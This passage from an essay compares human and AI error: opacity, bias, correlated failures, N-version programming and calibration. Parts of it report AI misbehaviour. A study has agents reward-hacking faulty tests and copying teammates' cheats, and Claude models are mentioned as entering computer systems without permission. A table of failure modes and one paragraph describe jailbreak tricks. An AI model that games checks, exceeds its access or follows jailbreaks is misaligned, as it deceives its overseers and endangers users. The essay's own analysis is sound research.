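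Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, grants that AI may be just as transparent as people but rejects line 4 because of what AI's hidden processes might lead to. Some writers fear that a powerful AI system told to make paper clips would turn the whole universe into them. Hill says no human would decide to do this, however little we understand human decisions. He calls human opacity "stable, uniform, and safe" because human brains evolved slowly in similar environments. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. A plausible explanation from such a system would not be reassuring, since it could disguise the danger.

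People are less uniform than this suggests. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), more than 1,300 Greek teachers marked sample exercises out of ten before the main part of an experiment on AI grading. The average mark was about 6.6, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Some of that spread may come from the exercises, which differed by subject, but a student would still have reason to care who was marking. Copies of one fixed program, by contrast, give the same answer to the same X-ray.

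Hill could reply that by "uniform" he only means that hidden human processes stay within a familiar range. The teachers disagreed about marks, but presumably none of them marked an essay by the colour of its paper. That is a fair defence of "uniform", but "safe" is harder to defend because the familiar range includes wars and massacres. Long experience has given people some idea of which humans are dangerous and how to restrain them, which is a reason to be more careful with something unfamiliar.

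Like the AI in the paper clip example, a fracture program might use a strange method that nobody intended, such as reading the label in the corner of an X-ray instead of the bone. But it can only report whether it finds a fracture, so it has no way to acquire factories. The danger is greater with AI systems that can act on their own, like the Claude models that got into real computer systems without permission.

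Hill says there would perhaps be no relevant difference between people and opaque AI if opaque AI were all of one kind, changed as slowly as people do, and had proved equally predictable over a long time. A fracture program that had stayed the same for ten years and read millions of X-rays would partly meet this condition. His argument therefore applies more to new and changing systems than to AI as a whole. It also supports a demand for evidence of safety, which a long record of testing might provide even if nobody could explain the program's individual answers.

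### When a shared flaw is an excuse

These replies suggest a general test. A flaw that AI and humans share gives them equal standing only if its size, consequences and remedies are the same in both. Size means how often the flaw causes errors and how serious those errors are. Consequences include how many people one mistake can harm and whether anyone can undo it. Remedies matter because it is reasonable to expect more repair where repair is easy.

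Suppose a hospital's radiologists and its program each examine 10,000 fractures a year and miss 500, with equally serious results. A $20,000 update would halve the program's misses, while training with the same effect on the radiologists would cost $2 million. Preventing a missed fracture would then cost $80 with the update and $8,000 with the training. A hospital willing to pay up to $1,000 to prevent each miss should insist on the update but not the training. This would not be a double standard, because the same limit applies to both. After the update, the program would miss half as many fractures as the radiologists, so the hospital would have reason to rely on it more.

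Zerilli and colleagues also apply the parity argument to bias. They argue that because humans are biased too, bias alone cannot justify a higher standard of transparency for AI. But they believe bias is usually easier to correct in AI than in people. A person's racial prejudice often persists despite evidence against it, whereas developers can retrain a system that wrongly rejects Asian people's passport photographs on a wider range of faces. If they are right, that is a reason to use AI, but it also makes human bias a weaker excuse for leaving bias in AI uncorrected.

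Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, points out that retraining an AI on more data may not help when the data record a widespread injustice, because the larger collection contains the same pattern. She discusses COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders in the United States will offend again. It wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people, and wrongly predicted no reoffending more often for white people. Its owner rejects many of the criticisms, and the dispute is partly about which definition of fairness to use. Hill adds that AI may create new forms of discrimination and new ways to hide them. Where it does, AI bias and human bias are different flaws, so the parity argument does not apply.

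Scale is another possible difference, since one algorithm can decide about millions of people. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court's rulings also bind everyone in the country. They think standards should rise with the stakes, whoever decides. The comparison with supreme courts is sound, but their standard also implies that a program used in a thousand hospitals needs closer checking than one radiologist does, even if both make mistakes at the same rate.

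Susienka sees a difference between AI and human experts that would remain even if they always reached the same conclusions. She argues that a defendant facing life in prison deserves a decision by somebody who understands what that sentence means for a human life and takes responsibility for it. She calls this bearing the moral weight, and concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. Her argument concerns trust in the full sense, so a better error rate would not answer it. But it leaves room for AI advice, since a doctor could use a program's recommendation and still take responsibility for the decision. Having a human decide also doesn't guarantee that anyone bears the moral weight, because a judge who signs forty orders in a morning may bear very little of it. Some patients would also give up this kind of respect for a better chance of a correct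 diagnosis.

### Whether people get off too lightly

Line 3 of the double standard argument assumes that human explanations are already good enough, but Zerilli and colleagues' own evidence gives reasons to doubt this. If judges' stated reasons may conceal their real ones, and higher courts rarely overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was honest, a defendant could reasonably ask judges for more transparency. Equal treatment would then mean raising the standard for people rather than lowering it for AI.

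Martin Justin, in another chapter of *Beyond Algorithms*, objects to Zerilli and colleagues' comparison of official decisions with everyday ones. Someone who chooses a restaurant owes nobody a detailed explanation, but refusing parole takes away a person's freedom. Zerilli and colleagues can accept this, because they favour regular independent reviews of performance wherever the stakes are high. They still disagree with Justin about how much detail an explanation needs, and existing court practice does not settle that question.

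*Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (2025) takes the more demanding side, accepting opaque AI for recommending films but not for justice. It argues that asking for transparency from AI can make the whole justice system more transparent. For instance, a judge who uses a risk score needs to know what it means, and mock jurors who see the label "high risk" greatly overestimate the probability it represents. Requiring courts to replace the label with a number would correct this human error as well as a weakness in the software.

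People cannot be expected to be as transparent as machines. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention that humans have a right to privacy, which protects them from intrusive inspection. An employer may examine every step of a program's calculation but should not demand access to a clerk's private thoughts. Courts could still ask judges to record which factors they weighed, and could compare their decisions in similar cases.

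The purpose of the explanation also matters. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) holds that people want "justification to an extent" from humans and machines, and that they currently need AI to help them explain decisions they based on it. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, similarly argue that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is *correct*, which is different from revealing how it reached the decision. A radiologist who points to a thin dark line across the bone meets this standard, whatever happened in her brain, and a program that marks the same line comes close to meeting it. This standard is fairer to AI than a demand for full transparency, but it also excludes many human decisions that rest on an unexplained hunch.

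### The same mark from a colleague or a computer

People treat identical output differently depending on its source, though not always to AI's disadvantage. In the main part of their preregistered experiment, Goulas and colleagues showed each of 1,339 teachers a student's exercise marked five out of ten, with a list of which of its five answers were right. The mark was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which had four right answers and deserved an eight, and too lenient for the rest, which had one right answer and deserved a two. The researchers told teachers, at random, that either a human colleague or an AI grader had given the mark, and asked what mark the work deserved.

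Goulas and colleagues measured the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one. When the given mark was too harsh, the average distance was 1.4 points under the human label and 1.6 under the AI label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, they estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance under the human label (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). When the given mark was too lenient, the distances were 1.9 and 1.8 points, a difference that could easily have been chance. The confidence interval for lenient marks included an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so the experiment does not rule out an effect of the label on lenient marks.

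The teachers therefore corrected less of a harsh grading error when they thought a computer had made it. Yet in a survey afterwards they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade, averaging about −1 on a scale from −5 to +5. Like the students who relied on AI without trusting it, the teachers did not act as their stated attitude would suggest.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that the teachers deferred to the AI because they thought it more able. This explanation is doubtful, because the researchers also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both situations. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, which makes it harder to tell cause from effect.

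Other experiments with labels suggest that no single prejudice for or against AI applies to every task. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), labeling AI-written versions of a text "Human Generated" raised their share of choices from 51% to 68%. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, and telling them that an AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive.

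When people are stricter with AI, it may be because they only imagine they understand human decision-makers, as researchers argue in work described by The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. The researchers conclude that demanding more transparency from algorithms that are more accurate than people may harm society, though the magazine adds that the algorithms must first be shown to be more accurate. Even if the researchers are right about the illusion, it only explains why people hold the stricter standard. There can still be good reasons for that standard, such as a flaw being easy to fix in AI or AI's short track record.

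We also can't tell from a double standard alone which of the two standards should change. In the Greek experiment the fair mark was known, and the teachers came closer to it when they applied the stricter standard. They could have become consistent by deferring to colleagues as much as to the AI, but their students would have been worse off.

Because the teachers had a list of right and wrong answers, they also did not need to know who had given the mark. A doctor who cannot check a result herself does need to know who or what produced it. Suppose that 20% of the wrists she sends for an X-ray are broken, that her colleague misses 5% of fractures and a program misses 10%, and that neither ever reports a fracture that isn't there. After a report of "no fracture", the chance that the wrist is broken is about 1.2% if the report came from the colleague and 2.4% if it came from the program. She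 is therefore right to doubt the program's report more, even though the two reports are identical.

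## When errors happen together

Suppose the doctor's colleague and the program each missed 5% of fractures. The doctor would then have equal reason to believe a report of "no fracture" from either. But a hospital choosing between radiologists and programs would also need to know whether each group's mistakes tend to happen together, because the risks can differ greatly even when the error rates are the same.

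### The same average with a different spread

Imagine 1,000 hospitals that each examine one broken wrist a day, with a 1% chance of missing the fracture. Together they miss 10 fractures a day on average, whether or not the misses are related. Correlation changes how far a single day can be from that average. If *n* units each err with probability *p*, and every pair has error correlation *r*, the variance of the number of errors is:

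*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Each unit adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and its correlation with each of the other *n* − 1 units adds *r* times that amount. Each hospital is correlated with 999 others, so even a weak correlation can add more to the variance than the hospital's own *p*(1 − *p*). The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| Error correlation | Average misses per day | Standard deviation |
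|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 |
| 1 | 10 | about 99 |

With no correlation, the hospitals nearly always miss between 4 and 16 fractures a day. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of daily misses is three times the average, which is possible only if many days have few misses and a few days have very many. With a correlation of 1, the hospitals miss no fractures on 99 days out of 100 and all 1,000 on the other day.

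The spread wouldn't matter in the long run if every missed fracture did the same harm regardless of the others. But suppose surgeons can repair only 50 late-discovered fractures a day. They can repair practically all of them if the misses are independent, but if the hospitals all fail together, 950 of the 1,000 patients go without treatment.

Correlation can also reduce risk when a single error is enough to cause disaster. Suppose 1,000 clerks know a secret and each has a 1% chance of leaking it. If they act independently, the secret will almost certainly get out, but if either all of them leak it or none do, there is a 99% chance it stays secret.

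Giving all 1,000 hospitals the same program doesn't necessarily make the correlation 1, because each hospital X-rays a different wrist. If the program fails only on oddly shaped bones, and patients with such bones arrive at random, the copies will miss about 10 fractures a day, much as independent radiologists would. The copies fail together when something affects them all, such as a faulty update or a change in image format. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which many units fail at once because they share a component, an input or a design.

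### What correlation does to checking

When several readers examine the same X-ray, they do share an input, and correlation determines how much their agreement is worth. Suppose three readers are each wrong 10% of the time and the hospital follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Voting therefore reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If the readers are identical copies, they make the same errors and the rate stays at 10%. If they share one answer half the time and judge independently otherwise, the rate is 6.4%.

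A less accurate reader may therefore give a better second opinion. Suppose two radiologists each miss 5% of fractures, with an error correlation of 0.5. Together they miss about 2.6%. If the second reader is instead a program that misses 10%, independently of the radiologist, together they miss only 0.5%. Leaving false alarms aside, the patient is better off with the program. The parity argument leaves out this possibility because it covers only the flaws that AI and people share. The benefit shrinks if the radiologist sees the program's answer first and tends to follow it.

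### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers use the same or very similar models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes its effect on someone who applies to several employers or banks. If they all rely on the same model, applying to several gives the applicant little more chance of success than applying to one.

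Retraining the model separately for each employer may not help. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, and the training data cover 1,000 people chosen at random. The data have a 37% chance of including nobody from the group, and if they don't include anyone, every model trained on them may reject the group's members. With data on 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues distinguish such gaps from errors caused by random choices during training, which retraining on the same data can correct.

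Models from different companies may make the same mistakes too, so buying from several companies may be a weaker remedy than it seems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where questions usually had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

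Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes will be shared. This makes models less reliable for checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it scored less accurate models too highly because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

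They also simulated hiring, with 20 models rating 60 résumés and each firm interviewing the top quarter. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, and if all firms used the same model, 75% would get none. Random choice is a poor standard, since some applicants are unsuitable and good human recruiters would reject them too. In another simulation, in which each firm had one post to fill, a shared model even helped the applicants who found jobs, because the strongest got several offers and could take the one they liked best.

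### Whether difficulty explains the agreement

The 33% baseline for HELM assumes that a mistaken model is equally likely to choose any wrong option. But exam writers try to include a wrong option that is more tempting than the others. If three quarters of mistaken answers went to that option and the rest were split evenly, two independent models that were both wrong would choose the same answer about 59% of the time, almost exactly the rate Kim and colleagues found. They acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for differences between wrong answers or between questions.

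*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed both leaderboards with a baseline that accounts for difficulty. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) Two students who get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong will have similar results even if neither copied. The paper therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to predict each model's chance of success from its ability and the difficulty of the item. It treated every answer option as an item, so a tempting wrong answer is an item that is hard to reject. It then tested whether the errors left unexplained were still correlated. Much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

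This seems to show that the models don't share blind spots, but the method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. If every model has the same blind spot, the calculation will classify the affected questions as hard and find no remaining correlation. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models alone. The models' errors seemed hardly correlated, although the models probably share much of their design and training. The correlation became visible once the analysis included models from other companies.

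The HELM results could therefore mean that the models are nearly independent once difficulty is taken into account, or that they are so alike that no model in the set is different enough to reveal the similarity. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation is right. They do find some monoculture among the Hugging Face models, which are more varied, because those models fall into groups that match their developers and families more closely than any subject they are good at.

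The dispute matters little to a hospital that wants to combine three programs. If all three miss the same fractures, voting won't help, whether the cause is a shared design or a blurred image. The dispute matters much more for the parity argument, because people may find the same cases difficult. If difficulty explains why AI models fail together, a panel of radiologists may be no safer than the three programs.

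A study of forecasting has a similar problem with its baseline. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini for the probability of "yes" on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, a range taken from earlier research on other questions.

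The figure of 0.77 is less impressive than it looks, because every forecaster's error on a question is measured against the same outcome. Suppose that half of all questions turn out "yes", and two people toss separate coins to decide whether to forecast 30% or 70%. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86 even though their forecasts are independent. Until somebody measures human forecasters in the same way on the same questions, the study can't show that AI forecasts are more alike than human ones. Spiro also found no sign that Metaculus forecasters began to follow the models after ChatGPT appeared, but the test would probably have missed a small effect.

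### How people come to make the same mistakes

Engineers once hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the answer that most versions gave. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 test cases.

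Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million new cases. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, calculates that independent failures would have produced 127 joint failures, about a tenth as many.

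Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Others checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. The shared faults occurred at both universities, so a single bad teacher can't explain them. The student with the most experience of such systems wrote a program with several of them.

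About half of the faults affected more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing catches unusual mistakes more easily, so the mistakes left over tend to be typical human ones. Some supporters of the voting method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

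Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why independent work does not guarantee independent failure. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular case. Two programs written independently both fail on that case with probability θ². Averaged over all cases, the probability that both fail is:

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

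If failures were independent, only the squared average would remain. They are therefore independent only if θ is the same for practically every case, meaning that practically no case is harder than another. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, think this probably never happens.

The same reasoning applies to radiologists. Suppose that 20% of X-rays are so unclear that each radiologist has a 50% chance of misreading them, and that nobody misreads the rest. Each radiologist is then wrong 10% of the time. A majority of three is wrong on half of the unclear X-rays, which is also 10% of the total. The majority is therefore no more accurate than a single radiologist, even though the three have never met or copied from one another.

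People also share training and doctrine (the rules an organisation teaches all its members). If the standard textbook leaves out a rare fracture, a generation of radiologists may miss it, just as every model may fail on a group missing from the training data. If a national guideline rules out X-rays for a certain kind of injury, careful doctors will miss the same fractures because they follow the guideline. In both examples, θ rises for everyone at once.

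Using different methods can reduce shared errors. Popov and Littlewood describe a later version of the model, in which cases that are hard for one method may be easy for another. Suppose half of all X-rays are blurred, radiologists misread 20% of the blurred ones and none of the sharp ones, and a program misreads 20% of the sharp ones and none of the blurred ones. Each is wrong 10% of the time, but they are never wrong together, whereas with independent errors both would be wrong 1% of the time. Real programs and radiologists are unlikely to complement each other this well, but the example shows why pairing a person with a machine can be better than pairing two people.

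### The same task for people and AI

Forty years after the original experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI systems that write software (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They made 69 attempts with different systems, models and programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 test cases, and they then ran each of these programs on a million new cases.

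The table compares the two experiments, including the average result of a vote among three programs. For the human-written programs, this average can be calculated from Knight and Leveson's counts of how many failed together.

| | Human programs | AI programs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested on a million cases | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
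| Average failures of a majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| Cases on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Such cases expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

A single AI-written program failed about half as often as a single human-written one. But voting removed about 95% of the human programs' failures and only 66% of the AI programs', so three human programs together were more reliable than three AI programs. The AI programs failed together on fewer cases, but more of them tended to fail on each of those cases. Among the AI programs that failed at least once, 121 of the 210 pairs failed on exactly the same cases. No two human programs failed on exactly the same cases, since no two failed the same number of times.

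Most of the shared AI failures came from one mistake in geometry. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The error appeared in programs written in different languages by different companies' AI systems.

This is the most direct comparison available between correlated human and AI errors, and it counts against AI. But it covers one small task, and one common mistake accounts for most of the result. The two teams also used different random cases and different reference programs. Shape of Code adds that later experiments with human programmers found much lower error rates, so the students may not represent professionals.

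A broader study, which included no human-written programs, also found that AI-written programs fail together. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems. A vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 27% when all three programs came from one model. Asking a model to reason step by step or to be unconventional made almost no difference.

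Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models were less like those of other models, whereas Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors. Both results may be correct, because the first study counted how often programs failed the same tests, while the second counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Neither result is a firm basis for predicting that AI systems will grow more alike as they improve.

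### Mistakes that spread

Errors can also become correlated when one decision-maker copies another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in about 20,000 AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could report the fault or submit honest code, but the rules forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

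Agents using one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw them in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds in networks where honest agents said nothing, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none cheated.

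When agents copy each other's work, the average error rate can change as well as the spread, so testing one agent alone can badly underestimate how often a team will go wrong. Any claim about an agent's reliability should therefore include whose work the agent can see.

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid also points out that people are more likely to break a rule when they see others break it with approval. The experiments had no human participants, so they don't show whether people or AI agents are more easily led.

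### When AI errors are more correlated than human ones

Consulting three copies of a fixed fracture-detection program is no better than consulting one, because all three will give the same answer for the same X-ray. Human radiologists may share a great deal of training, but they clearly differ from AI in that no two of them are identical copies.

Shared updates are the other clear case. A faulty update can reach a thousand hospitals or every car in a driverless fleet overnight. A bad medical guideline can also mislead doctors across a whole country, but they adopt it at different times and some ignore it, which gives others a chance to notice that patients are doing worse. But one good update repairs every copy of a program, while a corrected guideline spreads as slowly as the bad one did.

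In these cases the parity argument fails even if AI and people have the same error rate, because the shared flaw has different consequences. A hospital can reduce the difference by installing an update on a few machines first or keeping an older version of the program for comparison.

Nobody has shown that errors are generally more correlated between models from different companies than between people. The missile program is evidence that they can be more correlated on one task. The leaderboards do not settle the matter, since they include no human answers and the agreement on HELM may come from the difficulty of the questions.

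The risk of shared errors also depends on whether the AI works alongside people or replaces them. If a hospital adds a program as a second reader of X-rays, the program may make different mistakes from the hospital's radiologists. But a country that replaces all its radiologists with that program loses the variation in their mistakes, even if the program misses no more fractures than they did.

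## What kinds of mistakes people and AI systems make

A radiologist at the end of a night shift and a program reading images from an unfamiliar X-ray machine may each miss 5% of fractures. A shorter shift would help the radiologist but not the program. To compare them, a hospital needs to know how often each makes errors, why, what triggers them and how serious the results can be.

### Failure modes on each side

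The first five rows of the table are human failure modes, and the last four are AI failure modes. The severities are rough because they depend on the job.

| Failure mode | Cause | Trigger | Severity | Counterpart on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | The body needs rest | Long shifts, night work | Mostly slips, some fatal | None |
| Fear and anger | Strong emotion overrides judgment | Danger, insult, loss | From rudeness to killing | No clear one |
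| Intoxication | Alcohol or drugs | Drinking before a task | Often severe | None |
| Inattention | People can attend to little at once | Distraction, monotony | Depends on what the person misses | Partial |
| Self-interest | The person gains from a wrong decision | Bonuses, bribes, targets | Up to large frauds | Partial |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Gaps in the training data | A new machine, a rare patient | Varies, but every copy shares it | Inexperience |
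| Crafted inputs | An attacker exploits a model's quirks | A deliberate attack | As bad as the system's powers allow | Partial: fraud |
| Confident invention | The model produces plausible text without the facts | A question beyond what it has learned | From nuisance to dangerous advice | Bluffing, false memories |
| Pursuit of the score | Training rewards passing a check | A check that is easier to pass than the task | From shoddy work to break-ins | Teaching to the test |

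Fatigue and intoxication are the clearest differences, since a fixed program reads an X-ray the same way whether it comes first or ten-thousandth. Other human failings have partial parallels in AI. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, note that some language models, perhaps like people, lose track of what is in the middle of a long document. They also mention researchers who tested whether models do better when offered cash or threatened with death, but such tests are far from enough to show that a model can panic.

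Some tricks that make chatbots break their rules also work on people, such as pretending to be someone else or saying that the request is a joke. But one group got chatbots to answer dangerous questions by posing them in pictures made of typed characters, which would not fool a person.

People and AI systems pursue scores in similar ways. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines *reward hacking* as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". A call-centre worker who hangs up on difficult customers to keep the average call short does the same thing.

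Whether a failure counts as human or AI error also depends on how far back someone traces it. In April 2026 the technology writer Om Malik traced every major outage to a person. In 2021, for example, someone at Facebook ran a command that should have been reviewed first, and Instagram and WhatsApp went down for six hours. By that method, every AI error is also a human error, because people chose the training data. A fair comparison has to trace both human and AI failures only as far back as the person or system that made the decision.

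### Schneier and Sanders on weird mistakes

Schneier and Sanders think AI mistakes stand out for their "weirdness", not for how often they happen or how much harm they do. Human mistakes tend to come at the edge of what a person knows. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. People also predictably make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted.

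Schneier and Sanders argue that language models make mistakes almost evenly across all subjects. A model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to produce the claim that cabbages eat goats, and both answers would sound equally confident. Many safeguards rely on knowing how people fail. For example, casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff write on the correct limb before surgery. Schneier and Sanders conclude that AI needs some new safeguards.

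The essay appeared in January 2025 without measurements for its central claim, but later studies have tested most of it. Their results count against the idea that errors are spread evenly. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave leading models from six companies 41 questions about financial documents, each designed to require two to five linked look-ups. When the folder held only the relevant documents, all six models answered every two-step question correctly, but their accuracy on five-step questions ranged from 55% to 86%. The errors were concentrated in the longer chains, where a junior analyst would probably also make most mistakes.

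A model's mistakes can still look random to the person using it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the common experience of getting a correct answer to one prompt and a confident wrong answer to a similar-looking one. Small changes in wording or formatting can cause this. Schneier and Sanders concede that people are sensitive to wording too, as pollsters know.

### Whether people and models find the same things hard

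On some tasks, models struggle with the same cases as people, so users can guess from their own experience when to be careful. *HUME* (2025) compared the two across 19 combinations of task and language and found a rank correlation of 0.52, where 1 means the same order of difficulty and 0 means no relation. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested how vision models group the parts of an image. The strongest models agreed more closely with people about which items were hard than the average pair of people did with each other.

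Problems that are hard for people can also be harder for an AI system, though it may still solve most of them. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) used 200 Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word. Three people attempted each puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95% of the puzzles that all three people solved and 73% of those that all three missed.

In other studies the relation disappears or reverses. *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, a 2026 meta-analysis of automatic marking, found that answers on which human markers disagreed were not reliably harder for models to mark. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of question. Models did best on mathematics and algorithms and worst on vision, while for people it was the other way round.

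*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set visual tasks such as counting regions and tangled loops. Three people averaged 96%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 11%. Claude Fable 5, which does very well on tests of reasoning and coding, scored under 4%. Because the exam was designed to make models fail, it favours questions that are hard for models and easy for people. It therefore proves that strange failures exist, but it can't show how common they are in ordinary work.

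Most of these results suggest that the mistakes of people and AI systems partly overlap. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also found partial overlap. Committees of three people answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and a model answered 65.3% correctly. The errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models. How hard a question seems to a user is therefore some guide to whether a language model will get it wrong, but a poor guide on visual tasks.

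### Whether confidence gives mistakes away

The rest of the claim is that models sound equally sure whether they are right or wrong. Researchers test this by measuring *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right on 80% of the answers they call 80% certain.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 11 models with their accuracy on six sets of questions. On average, the models' confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long observed in people. For example, when the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their confidence was 34% and their accuracy was about 10%. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 81% and their accuracy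 was 92%.

The models behind this average also differed widely. For five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true chance of being right. For the other six, the correlation was only 0.48. Some models available in 2025 therefore tended to be more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models with a person. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103 and the person 0.105, but five of the models did worse than random guessing.

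Despite the near-tie at the top, the person was better than Gemini at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, and Gemini was right on 82.7% of questions, compared with 70.5% for the person. If each had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the person 0.208. The person's actual score was about half lower than that, while Gemini's was little more than a quarter lower. This was a single volunteer, and some questions were obviously unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. But *SciPredict* (2026) reports a similar difference in predicting the results of scientific experiments, where experts' confidence tracked their accuracy and the models' confidence did not.

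In Sánchez's test with only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in every answer. Its confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right 83% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated. The answers it rated at 90% or more averaged 94.5% confidence, and 94.8% of them were correct. The automatic grader marked some correct answers as wrong, so the true gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and its accuracy may be smaller. Even so, Schneier and Sanders' description fits GPT-5.6 Sol well and Claude Fable 5 badly.

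Their remark about "I don't know" has held up better. In the Dutch experiment, 47 of one person's 79 wrong answers were blanks. GPT-5.6 Sol had 28 wrong answers, and left 7 of them blank only because it ran out of room while going over the same candidates. None of the models in Sánchez's test declined to answer either, although the test demanded an answer and gave no credit for abstaining. The better-calibrated models in *ConfidenceBench* also rarely declined, but gave a low probability instead. Users may therefore miss a warning if they read only the answer and don't ask for a probability.

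### Why a comparison has to name the system

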